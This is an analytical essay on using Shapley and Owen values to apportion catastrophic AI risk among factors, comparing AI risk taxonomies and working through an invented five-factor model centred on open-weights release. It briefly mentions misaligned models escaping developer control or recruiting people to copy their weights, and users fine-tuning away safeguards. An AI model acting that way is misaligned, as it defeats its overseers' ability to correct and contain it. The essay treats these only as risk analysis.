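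Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013), in *The Shapley-Solidarity Value for Games with a Coalition Structure*, give the example of a family with a child, who for now contributes nothing but should still receive something. They call it "rather unfair" to split a group's total equally among its members when only one of them produces anything. Their alternative keeps Owen's calculation of what each part of a group could obtain, but credits members partly with each other's contributions. It would give a 4.5 units, b 1.5 and c 6. Their objection to equal splitting seems to apply to the nested value too, since it gives a and b equal shares here. The argument for giving the child a share rests on what a family owes its members, so it doesn't justify attributing part of the responsibility for lung cancer to a harmless dust.

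### Combinations that the nested value leaves out

Sastre and Trannoy's argument for the nested value does not rely on solidarity. Suppose earnings and capital income make up "market income", and transfers such as state benefits form the other category. Calculating the Owen value of earnings requires the inequality of earnings plus transfers, and of capital income plus transfers. Sastre and Trannoy doubt that such mixtures have any economic meaning. The nested value requires only the inequality of each market source, each category as a whole, and total income.

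The rule evaluates only sets of whole categories and parts of a single category with all other factors absent. For twelve factors in three categories of four, it uses 50 of the 4,096 possible combinations, compared with 176 for the Owen value. This means much less work when each combination needs an expert judgement or a long simulation.

But the combinations it leaves out can contain the evidence that matters. In the example these are a with c, which produces 12 units, and b with c, which produces none. Without those two numbers, nobody could tell which member of the category interacts with c:

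| What produces the 12 units | Owen value (a, b, c) | Nested value (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | 6, 0, 6 | 3, 3, 6 |
| b and c | 0, 6, 6 | 3, 3, 6 |
| all three together | 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 6 |

An equal split is a reasonable guess for an analyst who doesn't know which row is true, but it ignores that information when the analyst has it.

Kamijo makes the assumption more explicit by showing that the nested value is a weighted Shapley value of an altered game. In that game, members of a category can combine with outsiders only if every member joins. Political parties with strict voting discipline may work like this. For asbestos and the harmless dust, it would mean asbestos makes smoking more dangerous only when the dust is also present, which is false.

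The mixtures are also probably meaningful, since many households live on wages and benefits and have no investments. The nested value does use earnings with every other source equalised, and that combination seems no closer to real life.

Trannoy has supported both the nested value and the Owen value. Chantreuil and Trannoy (2011), in *Inequality decomposition values*, a later article with the same main title, recommend the Owen value because the contribution of labour income then doesn't depend on how finely someone subdivides welfare benefits. The nested value also has that property, so it isn't a reason to prefer either rule. In British household data, the choice of rule changes the contribution of earnings by about six percentage points. The argument about doubtful mixtures is strongest when nobody can estimate the mixed combinations at all. Otherwise, the Owen value makes better use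 of what the analyst knows.

### Categories within categories

Taxonomies often have more than two layers. Winter extended the Owen value to such structures in 1989. As Chantreuil and Trannoy describe it, the extension treats each block at a given level as a single player, then divides that block's share among its members at the level below.

Suppose a 12-unit interaction occurs only when three factors, each from a different category, are all present. With no level above the categories, each factor gets 4 units. If two of the categories are put under a common heading, that heading and the remaining category get 6 units each, so the factors get 3, 3 and 6, even though none has changed category. If the calculation used the report's headings as its levels, a heading added only to make the report easier to read would therefore change the shares.

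The nested value can also have several levels. Sastre and Trannoy show that if a whole list becomes one branch of a larger tree, the shares of its main categories all change by the same amount. For example, suppose a list has two categories with shares of 9 and 1, and the analyst adds a new branch beside it whose harms overlap with theirs. If the list's total falls from 10 to 6, each category loses 2 units, and the smaller one's share becomes −1.

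Sastre and Trannoy had this problem when they added taxes to their tree of income sources and the contribution of capital income became negative. They suggest that a better rule would preserve the ratio between such shares.

### Should a category of ten count the same as a category of one?

All the two-stage rules above give categories equal weight in the first stage. If a category of ten factors and a category of one produce 12 units together and nothing separately, each category gets 6. Weighting the categories by size would give them about 10.9 and 1.1.

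Kamijo derives a size-weighted version of the nested value from his altered game. The ordinary Shapley value of that game gives a, b and c 4 units each, so their categories get 8 and 4. Recovering the unweighted nested value requires weighting each factor by one divided by the number of factors in its category, and Kamijo sees little justification for those weights.

The 2010 paper by Calvo and Gutiérrez helps show how size weights and equal weights differ. With size weights, two factors from different categories each lose the same amount when the other's whole category is removed. Factors a and c would each lose their 4 units this way. With equal weights, each category loses the same total when the other is removed. That total is 6 units here, and a loses only 3 of them.

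Weighting categories by size makes more sense for groups of people than for risk factors. A union with ten thousand members could reasonably object to counting the same as a union with ten, but the number of factors in a category depends largely on how finely the analyst lists them. In the example, size weights raise the share of the category containing a and b from 6 to 8 only because it includes the null factor b. Adding eight more null factors would raise it to 10.9.

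Equal weights avoid that problem, but splitting a category can then increase its total, as in the misuse example. Size weights prevent the increase when a harm needs both halves of the split category, since misuse has 8 of the 12 units before and after the split. They don't prevent it when either half is enough to cause the harm. Without an independent reason to think that longer lists describe larger causes, equal weights are probably easier to defend.

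### Factors that fit several categories

Some factors fit more than one category. State pensions and unemployment benefits are public transfers, but Sastre and Trannoy point out that they are also a kind of delayed wage, because they usually depend on what a worker earned and paid in. Private pensions can count as insurance or as income from savings. Sastre and Trannoy conclude that no single tree of categories can contain all the relevant links, so they calculate the shares under three trees.

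In 2006, Albizuri and co-authors extended the Owen value to overlapping categories and called the results configuration values. An extension based on orders of arrival needs a rule for when a factor in two categories arrives. For example, if w shares one category with x and another with y, the timing of w's arrival affects how a 12-unit interaction that needs all three is divided.

If w arrives with the first of its categories, x or y always comes last, so x and y get 6 units each and w gets nothing. If w arrives with the second of its categories, it gets 6 units and x and y get 3 each. Putting w in only one category gives it 3 units whichever category is chosen, so averaging over those two taxonomies also gives it 3. Its Shapley value is 4.

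Listing a factor twice is therefore not a neutral compromise between two taxonomies. An analyst who is unsure where a factor belongs would do better to calculate the shares under each taxonomy and report the range.

### Rules and properties

The top row of this table shows the shares of a, b and c in the 12-unit example. The bottom row assumes twelve factors in three categories of four and includes the empty set. A dash means the rule gives no factor shares.

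| | Shapley | Aumann–Drèze | Whole categories | Owen | Nested | Nested, size-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the example | 6, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 6 (a and b), 6 (c) | 6, 0, 6 | 3, 3, 6 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Shares add up to the whole risk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A null factor gets nothing | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No | No |
| Adding a null factor leaves category totals unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
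| Grouping cannot change a factor's share of a two-factor interaction | Yes | No | – | Yes | No | No |
| Categories with equal effects get equal totals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subdividing factors in one category leaves the other categories' shares unchanged | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside factors change all members' shares equally | No | Yes (no change) | – | No | Yes | Yes |
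| Combinations that the rule uses | 4,096 | 46 | 8 | 176 | 50 | 50 |

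## Where published AI risk taxonomies place open-weights release

Any rule that groups risk factors into categories needs a taxonomy, and many taxonomies of AI risk have been published. They differ on where open-weights release belongs, though less than one might expect. Authors who discuss release directly mostly treat it as a route to misuse or discuss it apart from their risk categories. The case for placing it under structural risk or misalignment comes mainly from how authors define those categories.

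Published taxonomies classify harms, or routes to harm, while an Owen value calculation requires grouping the factors that combine to produce those harms. If a terrorist uses a downloaded model to make a pathogen, the attack is misuse under almost any taxonomy. But publishing the model is not necessarily a misuse factor, because it may also contribute to other kinds of harm. An analyst who borrows a taxonomy has to decide separately which group publication belongs in.

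### Access or diffusion

The structural category goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, most writers divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system misbehaves. They compared AI with the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking schedules forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one prominent interpretation, this contributed to the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

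They separate the perspectives by asking whether a change in one agent's behaviour would greatly reduce the chance of harm. If so, it makes sense to think about misuse or accidents. If the risk would stay about the same, it is more useful to ask what made the whole situation dangerous.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not mention open weights, but their definitions could place an open-weights release under either misuse or structural risk. They put the "access of a malicious individual" under misuse, and a developer restricts that access by keeping a model's parameters private. One of their structural questions is whether a technology produces "dual-use capabilities that could easily diffuse", and publishing the parameters makes diffusion about as easy as it can be.

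The counterfactual doesn't settle how to categorize release either, because its result depends on what other developers have done. If only one company has a model with some dangerous ability, its decision to publish changes the risk a great deal, which suggests classifying release as misuse. Withholding the model changes very little if five similar ones are already free to download, which suggests structural risk instead. Open-weights release could therefore move from misuse to structural risk because competitors published first.

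The original article offers structure as a perspective to use alongside misuse and accidents, so none of this is a defect in it. One of its examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, an accident with structural causes. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad next to competitors' cars. A later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, acknowledges that structural risks overlap with misuse and accidents. It adds that one could reserve the category for risks where structural causes are especially important, though its boundaries would then be vague. An analyst who uses this scheme for an Owen calculation must therefore add a tie-breaking rule, which the original article had no need for.

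### Release as a route to misuse

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, discuss release more directly. They divide risks into four categories by type of cause: malicious use (intentional), the AI race (environmental or structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). They discuss deliberate release under malicious use. In their example, a research team open-sources an AI system for biology because it could save lives, although someone else could use it to develop weapons. If many groups have such a system and only one thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, that group can publish it alone, so the least cautious group decides for everyone. In the same chapter, they propose requiring developers to show that a model poses minimal catastrophic risk before open-sourcing it.

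Leaks are harder to place in a single category. Hendrycks and colleagues list accidental leaks and thefts under organizational risks, and point out that anyone can duplicate an AI system by copying and pasting it. But their fictional example of malicious use also depends on a leak. In it, a biotechnology company shares its model with approved researchers, the full model appears on the internet a few weeks later, and an extremist group uses it to design a virus.

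Once the parameters are public, it matters little to the extremists whether the developer published them or someone leaked them. The placement therefore depends on how the analyst words the factor. In this scheme, "a developer chooses to publish" fits malicious use, while "anyone can obtain the parameters" falls under two categories because it covers both publication and leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues also include limits on access to powerful systems among their remedies for an AI race, so someone who sorted factors by remedy could put release under that category too.

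*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts risks by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system. The other two areas involve no bad intent. Mistakes are cases where the system causes harm without knowing it, and structural risks arise from interactions between many people, organizations or systems. The scheme is meant to group risks that developers can reduce in similar ways.

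Their discussion of misuse mentions public release twice. They note that model parameters are hard to secure after an irreversible public release, which may make some harms impossible to undo. They also warn that if a developer open-sources a model or someone steals it, others can easily remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further). Release is not among their examples of structural risk, which include dependence on AI companions, a gradual loss of human control and dictatorships that surveillance makes more stable.

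Shah and colleagues' definitions give one good reason to keep release out of the misalignment category. They say an examiner can assess misalignment from the model alone, but must look at how people deploy the model to assess the other three areas. Publishing a model doesn't change its goals, so release can't be a source of misalignment in this sense.

But half of their plan against misalignment assumes that training may fail. As a second line of defence, developers would treat the model like an untrusted employee, monitoring what it does and restricting what it can reach. They can't do this to a copy on somebody else's computer. If the analyst sorts factors by the defences they disable, open-weights release belongs to misalignment as much as to misuse. This seems a reasonable way to sort, since the scheme exists to organize defences.

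Shah and colleagues write that their four areas are "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and do not cover everything. In one example, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own parameters out of the company. For mixed cases like this, they suggest applying the defences from each area involved. This is sensible for an engineer, who can use two sets of defences at once, but it gives an analyst no rule for where to put release.

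### Release as a subject of its own

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the most prominent international assessment, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, an article on a law firm's blog, explains these as intended harm, harm from systems that fail or operate outside their intended limits, and broader harm to society from widespread deployment. Loss of control counts as a malfunction, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from a policy institute. The summary mentions open-weight models only after the three categories, in discussing the weaknesses of technical safeguards. Misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace.

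On this reading, open-weights release is a condition that weakens protection rather than a type of risk. The summary still links it to harm from misuse, so an analyst could defend either grouping it with the misuse factors or giving it its own category.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate headings for the safety and security of open-weight models and for loss of control. The text under the first heading concerns misuse, which it describes as a shared international interest because the risks spread irreversibly across borders. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is devoted entirely to such models. A separate heading in a research agenda may only mean that the subject needs its own specialists, so it is weak evidence that open-weights release forms a category of causes.

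*Risk Decomposition*, part of an online textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, sorts risks by who is responsible for them. It does not mention open weights, so readers have to infer where their release belongs. If a criminal uses a published model, the criminal's responsibility suggests that the risk is misuse. But the responsibility could also be shared among the developer who published the model, the volunteer who removed its safeguards, the website that hosts the altered copy and the criminal, which would make the risk systemic.

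These schemes differ on harms from interactions between several AI systems, as well as on release. The textbook counts these harms as misalignment, while Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as the product of such interactions.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that gathers risks from many earlier frameworks, classifies each entry in two ways. One classification records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The other uses seven domains, including misinformation, malicious actors, and failures of AI systems. None of the domains is about how developers release their models, so an analyst would probably have to divide the effects of release among several of them.

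Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveys more than a dozen such taxonomies and finds their coverage and categories "fairly subjective". One sorts risks by accountability and has separate types for criminal and state weaponization. Another sorts them by whether the danger enters before or after deployment, and a third by how advanced the AI is and who is acting. Chin instead describes each risk along seven dimensions, including intent, the number of agents involved and whether the path to harm is linear.

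Chin also draws step-by-step pathways for six risks. In the biological pathway, someone develops and deploys a capable design tool, and a malicious actor then uses it to make and release a pathogen. The cyberattack pathway follows the same order. In the pathway for sudden loss of control, the developer deploys a superintelligent system, which then acts on its own. Open-weights release is one way to deploy a model, so it would enter all three pathways at the deployment step, although two end in misuse and the third in loss of control.

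### The placements compared

In the last column, "Stated" means the source discusses public release in that place, and "Inferred" means the placement follows from the source's definitions or pathways.

| Source | Categories | Sorting principle | Where open-weights release appears | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accidents, structure | Whether changing one agent's behaviour would reduce the risk | Misuse (access) or structure (diffusion) | Inferred |
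| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, rogue AIs | Type of cause | Malicious use; leaks also under organizational risks | Stated |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Which actor, if any, has bad intent | Misuse | Stated |
| | | | Also misalignment, if one sorts by disabled defences | Inferred |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | How the harm comes about | Weakness of safeguards, outside the three categories | Stated in IISD's summary |
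| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Research priorities | Subject of research | Its own heading, with misuse as the harm | Stated |
| *Risk Decomposition* | Misuse, misalignment, systemic risk | Who is responsible | Misuse or systemic risk | Inferred |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Seven domains, plus a classification by cause | Which domain the risk belongs to; who caused it, with what intent and when | Several domains | Inferred |
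| Chin | Six risks, seven dimensions | Attributes of each risk | A shared step in several pathways | Inferred |

Published taxonomies most strongly support placing open-weights release under misuse. An analyst who put it there could cite Hendrycks and colleagues and Shah and colleagues directly, while one who chose structural risk or misalignment would have to argue from definitions. All three placements are defensible, but they are not equally common, so treating them as equally likely would overstate the disagreement.

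### Three effects of publishing a model

Open-weights release is hard to place in a single category because it has at least three effects. The best-documented is wider access for malicious users. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, check who its customers are and close accounts, but someone who has the weights can bypass these controls and fine-tune the refusals away. Shah and colleagues therefore want developers to test for dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed.

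Private models are not secure either. The second key update to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, published that November, reports that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. A realistic value function would therefore include some misuse risk even without open-weights release. How much risk release adds also depends on what the model can do. On biological weapons, Chin cites one study that found no support for the idea that public language models significantly raise the risk, and another in which recent models gave motivated people significant guidance.

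The second effect is that the developer can no longer recall or correct every copy. It can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it. This matters because people keep discovering abilities in old models. Shah and colleagues mention a case in which a model's performance on a cybersecurity benchmark rose by up to 20 times after researchers gave it tools and let it reason in steps. A company that keeps such a model on its own servers can add restrictions the same day, but once a model is published, anyone who kept a copy can use the discovery.

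The irreversibility of release is a reason to connect it with misalignment, but it also makes misuse worse, as the cybersecurity case shows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls for research on making models "unlearn" dangerous abilities before release and on tracing harmful models afterwards, because prevention can't be enough once the parameters are public.

There is less evidence for the third effect, on competition. The November 2025 update put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If the gap is still that small, a company that keeps a dangerous ability behind its own safeguards gains only months before people can download something similar. Shah and colleagues argue more generally that if only one developer adopts safeguards, an adversary can switch to a less secure system.

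The short gap also matters for Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual. Their taxonomy could place two models released on the same day differently if earlier open models already had the abilities of only one of them.

It is harder to say whether open models make other developers less careful. A company whose lead lasts only a few months might hurry its next model and test it less, or it might decide that an expensive race isn't worth winning if others can soon copy the result. The size of the lead is consistent with either response, so an analyst who includes this effect in a value function is mostly relying on judgement.

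Release could reduce some risks. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that restricting powerful AI to a trusted minority could help a government or company entrench its power, perhaps permanently. They call this "top-down" misuse, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. If wider access makes top-down misuse less likely and bottom-up misuse more likely, release has interaction terms with opposite signs within a single category. Release's share could then be small even though both effects are large.

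Several of these effects need at least three factors at once. The biological pathway requires a capable model, its release and a person with malicious aims. Losing control of published copies requires a capable model, its release and a flaw in the model's goals. Grouping can change a factor's Owen share only through interactions among three or more factors, so the uncertainty about where release belongs could affect its share as well as the category totals.

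### No published division of AI risk

A preliminary search found no published work that uses the Shapley or Owen value to divide catastrophic AI risk among its causes. The search could have missed an unpublished calculation inside a company, or one under another name, such as "average attributable fraction" in epidemiology.

The absence would not be surprising, since even a list of four factors would require 15 separate estimates of risk. Chin observes that AI risk modellers put less emphasis on numbers than is usual elsewhere, and assigns no probabilities or severities to the six pathways. Shah and colleagues leave defences designed for particular combinations of risk areas to future work. Developers have also had little practical need to work out what percentage of the danger comes from release, because they can choose their defences without it. Anyone calculating that percentage now has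 to start with assumed numbers.

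## A worked calculation: open-weights release in three taxonomies

All the numbers in the following model are invented. The model shows how the shares change when open-weights release moves from one category to another, and it is not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

There are five factors, each with a letter:

- W: open-weights release
- M: malicious actors, meaning people who want to use AI for mass harm
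- S: weak screening of DNA orders
- G: misaligned goals in an AI system
- R: racing between developers

With all five risk factors present, 40 out of 1,000 modelled futures contain a catastrophe that would not have happened without them. That total is the sum of six interaction terms.

| Term | Size | Story |
|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | Attackers get past the safeguards of a model on a company's own servers. |
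| G | 4 | A misaligned model escapes control inside the company that built it. |
| WG | 4 | A published model turns out to be misaligned, and nobody can correct every copy. |
| GR | 4 | A company in a hurry deploys a misaligned model that longer testing would have caught. |
| WMS | 12 | Attackers download a model, design a pathogen and order its DNA from a firm that doesn't recognise it. |
| WMR | 12 | A developer rushes to match a competitor and publishes a model without testing it, and attackers use it against power grids. |

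The story behind WMS is based on a real concern. Nobody can grow a newly designed pathogen until someone turns its digital sequence into a physical molecule, so the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats DNA synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard. But screening has often relied on similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI tools may be able to rewrite a dangerous function as a sequence that looks different. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' abilities in biology, includes a task on evading this screening. The paper recommends curbing that ability in all models and taking special care with open-weights ones.

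An analyst would normally estimate v for whole combinations and calculate the terms from those estimates. In this model v(M) = 4, v(M and S) = 4 and v(W and M) = 4, but v(W, M and S) = 16. The smaller combinations account for only 4 of that 16, so the WMS term is 12. Five factors have 31 combinations, and developers' published safety reports don't provide values of v for them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, rates one model's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offense. Even exact probabilities for those four risks would describe one model in the world as it is, rather than in a world with better DNA screening or less racing.

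The risk model also leaves out some likely interactions. Publishing a model's weights probably helps attackers somewhat even when DNA firms screen well and nobody is racing. A WM term would represent this effect. Adding it would raise W's share by the same amount in every taxonomy, because grouping doesn't affect how the Owen value divides a two-factor term.

### The share of open-weights release, term by term

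The three taxonomies differ only in where they put W:

- Misuse: {W, M, S}, {G}, {R}
- Misalignment: {M, S}, {W, G}, {R}
- Structural risk: {M, S}, {G}, {W, R}

W appears in three terms: WG, WMS and WMR. The Owen value splits each term equally among the categories that have factors in it, then splits each category's share equally among that category's factors in the term.

| Placement of W | From WG (4) | From WMS (12) | From WMR (12) | Total | Percentage of risk |
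|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 4/2 = 2 | 12/3 = 4 | 12/3 = 4 | 10 | 25% |
| Misuse | 4/2 = 2 | 12/3 = 4 | 12/4 = 3 | 9 | 22.5% |
| Misalignment | 4/2 = 2 | 12/2 = 6 | 12/3 = 4 | 12 | 30% |
| Structural risk | 4/2 = 2 | 12/2 = 6 | 12/4 = 3 | 11 | 27.5% |

Under misuse, WMS lies inside a single category, so its three factors get 4 units each. WMR spans two categories, so R gets half of it, and W and M split the other half.

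When W moves to misalignment, the factors of WMS fall into two categories. W is the only factor in that term from its category and gets 6 units, while M and S get 3 each. The factors of WMR are in three categories and get 4 units each. If W moves to structural risk instead, it again gets half of WMS, but it splits half of WMR with R.

The same steps give the other factors' shares:

| | W | M | S | G | R |
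|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 10 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| W under misuse | 9 | 11 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| W under misalignment | 12 | 11 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| W under structural risk | 11 | 13 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

Open-weights release is the largest factor when W is under misalignment, and malicious actors are the largest in the other three rows. Moving one item to a different category can therefore change which factor ranks first, even though all 31 risk estimates stay the same.

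G gets 8 units in every row because it contributes only alone or in combination with one other factor. For the same reason, being grouped with G doesn't affect W's share. W gets 12 units under misalignment because it is no longer grouped with M and S, and it would also get 12 in a category of its own.

Some of this doesn't depend on the invented sizes. If WMS has size x and WMR has size y, W gets

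2 + x/3 + y/4 under misuse,

2 + x/2 + y/3 under misalignment,

2 + x/2 + y/4 under structural risk.

For any positive x and y, W's share is smallest under misuse and largest under misalignment. The gap between those two shares is x/6 + y/12, or 3 units here. If both three-way terms were zero, there would be no gap.

This order is awkward for anyone who reads the shares as a measure of importance, because the placement with the most support in published taxonomies, under misuse, makes open-weights release look least important. The main argument for that placement is that release does most of its harm through malicious actors. But because W and M interact so much, they have to divide one category's part of WMR when they are grouped together.

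### What changed in the category totals

The category totals move much more than W's share does.

| Placement of W | Misuse total | Misalignment total | Structural total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| Misalignment | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| Structural risk | 16 | 8 | 16 |

Misuse accounts for 60% of the risk in the first row, 35% in the second and 40% in the third. Most of the change comes from relabelling W. Moving it out of misuse also moves its 9 units, whatever rule the analyst uses to divide the interactions. The rest of the change comes from the Owen value dividing the three-way terms differently.

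| Category | W's old share moves | Re-division | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W moves from misuse to misalignment* | | | |
| Misuse | −9 | −1 | −10 |
| Misalignment | +9 | +3 | +12 |
| Structural risk | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| *W moves from misuse to structural risk* | | | |
| Misuse | −9 | +1 | −8 |
| Misalignment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Structural risk | +9 | −1 | +8 |

In the first move, the re-division gives W another 3 units and takes 2 from R and 1 from S. R loses share although it stayed in the same category and its effects did not change. In the second move, W and M gain 2 units each, R loses 3 and S loses 1. These changes partly cancel within the categories, so the totals do not show all of them.

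The split between the two columns is also a convention. If the first move is valued at W's new share of 12 instead, misuse loses 12 units through relabelling and regains 2 through re-division. Relabelling explains most of the change under either convention.

Adding up the ungrouped Shapley values in each category isolates the effect of relabelling. The totals for misuse, misalignment and structural risk are 26, 8 and 6 with W under misuse; 16, 18 and 6 with W under misalignment; and 16, 8 and 16 with W under structural risk. These last totals match the Owen totals, although four of the five factors have different shares under the two rules. Comparing only the category totals in this case would therefore miss the changes made by the Owen value.

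### The same model under other rules

With the other rules that divide a total through categories, W's share changes again.

| Rule | W under misuse | W under misalignment | W under structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Owen | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Nested Shapley | 6.67 | 8 | 8 |
| Aumann–Drèze | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Units that Aumann–Drèze leaves unassigned | 20 | 28 | 32 |

The nested Shapley value splits everything a category gains from outside interactions equally among its members. With W under misuse, the category produces 16 units by itself, 4 from M and 12 from WMS. Its total is 24, so it gains 8 units from outside interactions, and each of its three members gets 2.67. W also gets a third of WMS, or 4 units, for a total of 6.67. Weak DNA screening (S) gets the same 2.67 units of the gain, although it has no interaction with G or R.

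The effect is stronger under misalignment. W and G produce 8 units by themselves and have a total of 20, so they split a gain of 12. Only 2 units of that gain come from GR, and the other 10 come from WMS and WMR, which describe people misusing published models. Misaligned goals play no part in those two terms, but G still receives half of the gain and ends up with 12 units, the largest share of any factor.

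The Aumann–Drèze rule counts only the risk that a category's factors produce on their own. W gets a third of WMS under misuse and half of WG under misalignment. It gets nothing under structural risk, because W and R produce no catastrophes without M or G. The rule then leaves 80% of the risk unassigned, and a reader who saw only the assigned shares might conclude that open-weights release was harmless.

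With W under misalignment, the largest factor is M by the Shapley value, W by the Owen value and G by the nested value. Naudot and colleagues find a milder disagreement in a model that predicts disease from symptoms, where the Shapley and Owen values rank the symptoms differently. They advise checking what would change under another rule before choosing one, and they treat a change in the top-ranked feature as a warning that the rules measure different things. In the open-weights calculation, the rule matters at least as much as the taxonomy. Moving W between categories changes its Owen value by at most 3 units, while switching from the Owen to the nested value with W under misalignment changes W's share by 4.

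### Splitting and merging

Suppose the analyst gives W its own category, next to {M, S}, {G} and {R}. W, M and S now get 12, 11 and 3 units, or 26 together, compared with 24 when they share a category. The whole difference comes from the WMR term. When W and M share a category, they get half of it, or 6 units. In separate categories they each get a third, or 8 units together, and R's share of the term falls from 6 to 4.

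This is the gain from splitting that data suppliers can exploit, and *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* has a general formula for it. Suppose n players are all necessary, and one of them splits into k players who are all necessary as well. Under the Shapley value, the combined share of those k players is

nk / (n + k − 1)

times what the original player had. In the game between categories, WMR starts with two necessary players, the misuse category and R. Splitting misuse in two multiplies its part by 4/3, from 6 to 8. With only two players at the start, further splitting can raise a player's part from a half to almost the whole.

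Even without categories, the shares depend on how the analyst divides the risk into factors. Suppose the analyst merges M and S into one factor, so that malicious actors and weak screening are either both present or both absent. WMS now has two factors instead of three, and W gets 6 units of it instead of 4. W's ungrouped share rises from 10 to 12, and the merged factor gets 14 units, compared with 16 for M and S separately.

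The Owen value gives the same figures if M and S share a category and the other factors each have their own. Merging two factors is the first stage of the Owen value without the second, so the list of factors is already a grouping, though a less visible one. Naudot and colleagues, who compare merged features with grouped ones in a fraud-detection example, regard merging as the answer to a different question because it scores the group but not its members. They recommend it only when the members form a real unit that people would interpret or remove together. Malicious actors and weak DNA screening don't form such a unit, because a government can improve the screening without changing anyone's aims.

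Listing factors more finely has the opposite effect. Releasing a model might require two steps, such as publishing the weights and the software needed to run them. If the analyst lists both steps and neither is useful alone, their combined share without grouping is 14.67 units instead of 10. Under the Owen value with both steps in the misuse category, they get 12 instead of 9. G and R keep their 8 units each, but M falls from 11 to 9 and S from 4 to 3. Under the Owen value, splitting a factor this way can reduce the shares of other factors in its category, but not those of factors in other categories.

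### If every factor is necessary, or any one is enough

Part of the effect in this model comes from WMS and WMR, which account for 24 of the 40 units. Two extreme cases show how much the effect depends on that share.

Suppose first that a catastrophe happens only when all five factors are present, so that a single interaction term contains the whole risk. Without grouping, W gets 1/5 of it. With grouping, each of the three categories gets 1/3, which is divided equally among its factors. W therefore gets 1/9 under misuse, where it is one of three factors, and 1/6 under misalignment or structural risk, where it is one of two. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008) prove the corresponding formula for any number of factors and categories in *The Axiomatic Approach to Three Values in Games with Coalition Structure*.

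These fractions do not depend on the probabilities. Two forecasters who put the risk at one in ten and one in a million would both give W a share of 1/9 if it is grouped under misuse and 1/6 if it is grouped under misalignment. A disagreement about W's percentage would be entirely about the taxonomy, so better forecasts could not settle it.

*Computing a Data Dividend* (2019), a paper on paying people for their data, illustrates this with a jigsaw puzzle that has value only when complete. Without grouping, every piece is worth the same. But if three people each assemble one region, the Owen value gives each region a third of the total, so a piece from a large region is worth less than one from a small region.

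Game theorists call a related result the Harsanyi paradox. Here, every member of a group gets less than it would alone, even though bargainers usually form groups to become stronger. If W had its own category, next to {M, S}, {G} and {R}, it would get a quarter of the risk. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga describe two rules that avoid the paradox in this case by giving larger categories more weight, so that every factor gets 1/5 under any taxonomy. One of them, which Levy and McLean proposed in 1989, weights each category by its number of factors.

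In the five-factor model, that rule gives W 11.5 units under misuse, 12.8 under misalignment and 11.67 under structural risk. The range is less than half as wide as the Owen value's, but grouping now affects the split within pairs. When W is under misuse, it gets 3 of the 4 units in WG because its category has three factors and G's has one. Adding a harmless entry would also raise its category's share, as with the size-weighted nested value. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga find such weights reasonable for political parties whose bargaining power grows with their size, but that reason doesn't apply to causes of harm.

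At the other extreme, each factor could cause a catastrophe without help from the others. Dehez (2023), in *Dividing the expected payoff resulting from joint actions*, studies several players who each have some chance of hitting a target, independently of one another. The probability that at least one succeeds is

v(S) = 1 − the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all i in S

where pᵢ is player i's chance. The interaction term of a set is the product of its members' chances, with a plus sign for an odd number of members and a minus sign for an even number.

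If five factors each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is about 49 per 1,000 futures. Each pair has a term of −0.1, and each set of three has a term of only 0.001. W gets 9.802 units without grouping, and putting it under misuse lowers that by about 0.0003, so the choice of taxonomy would barely affect W's own share. It would still affect the category totals, since W would add almost 10 units to whichever category included it.

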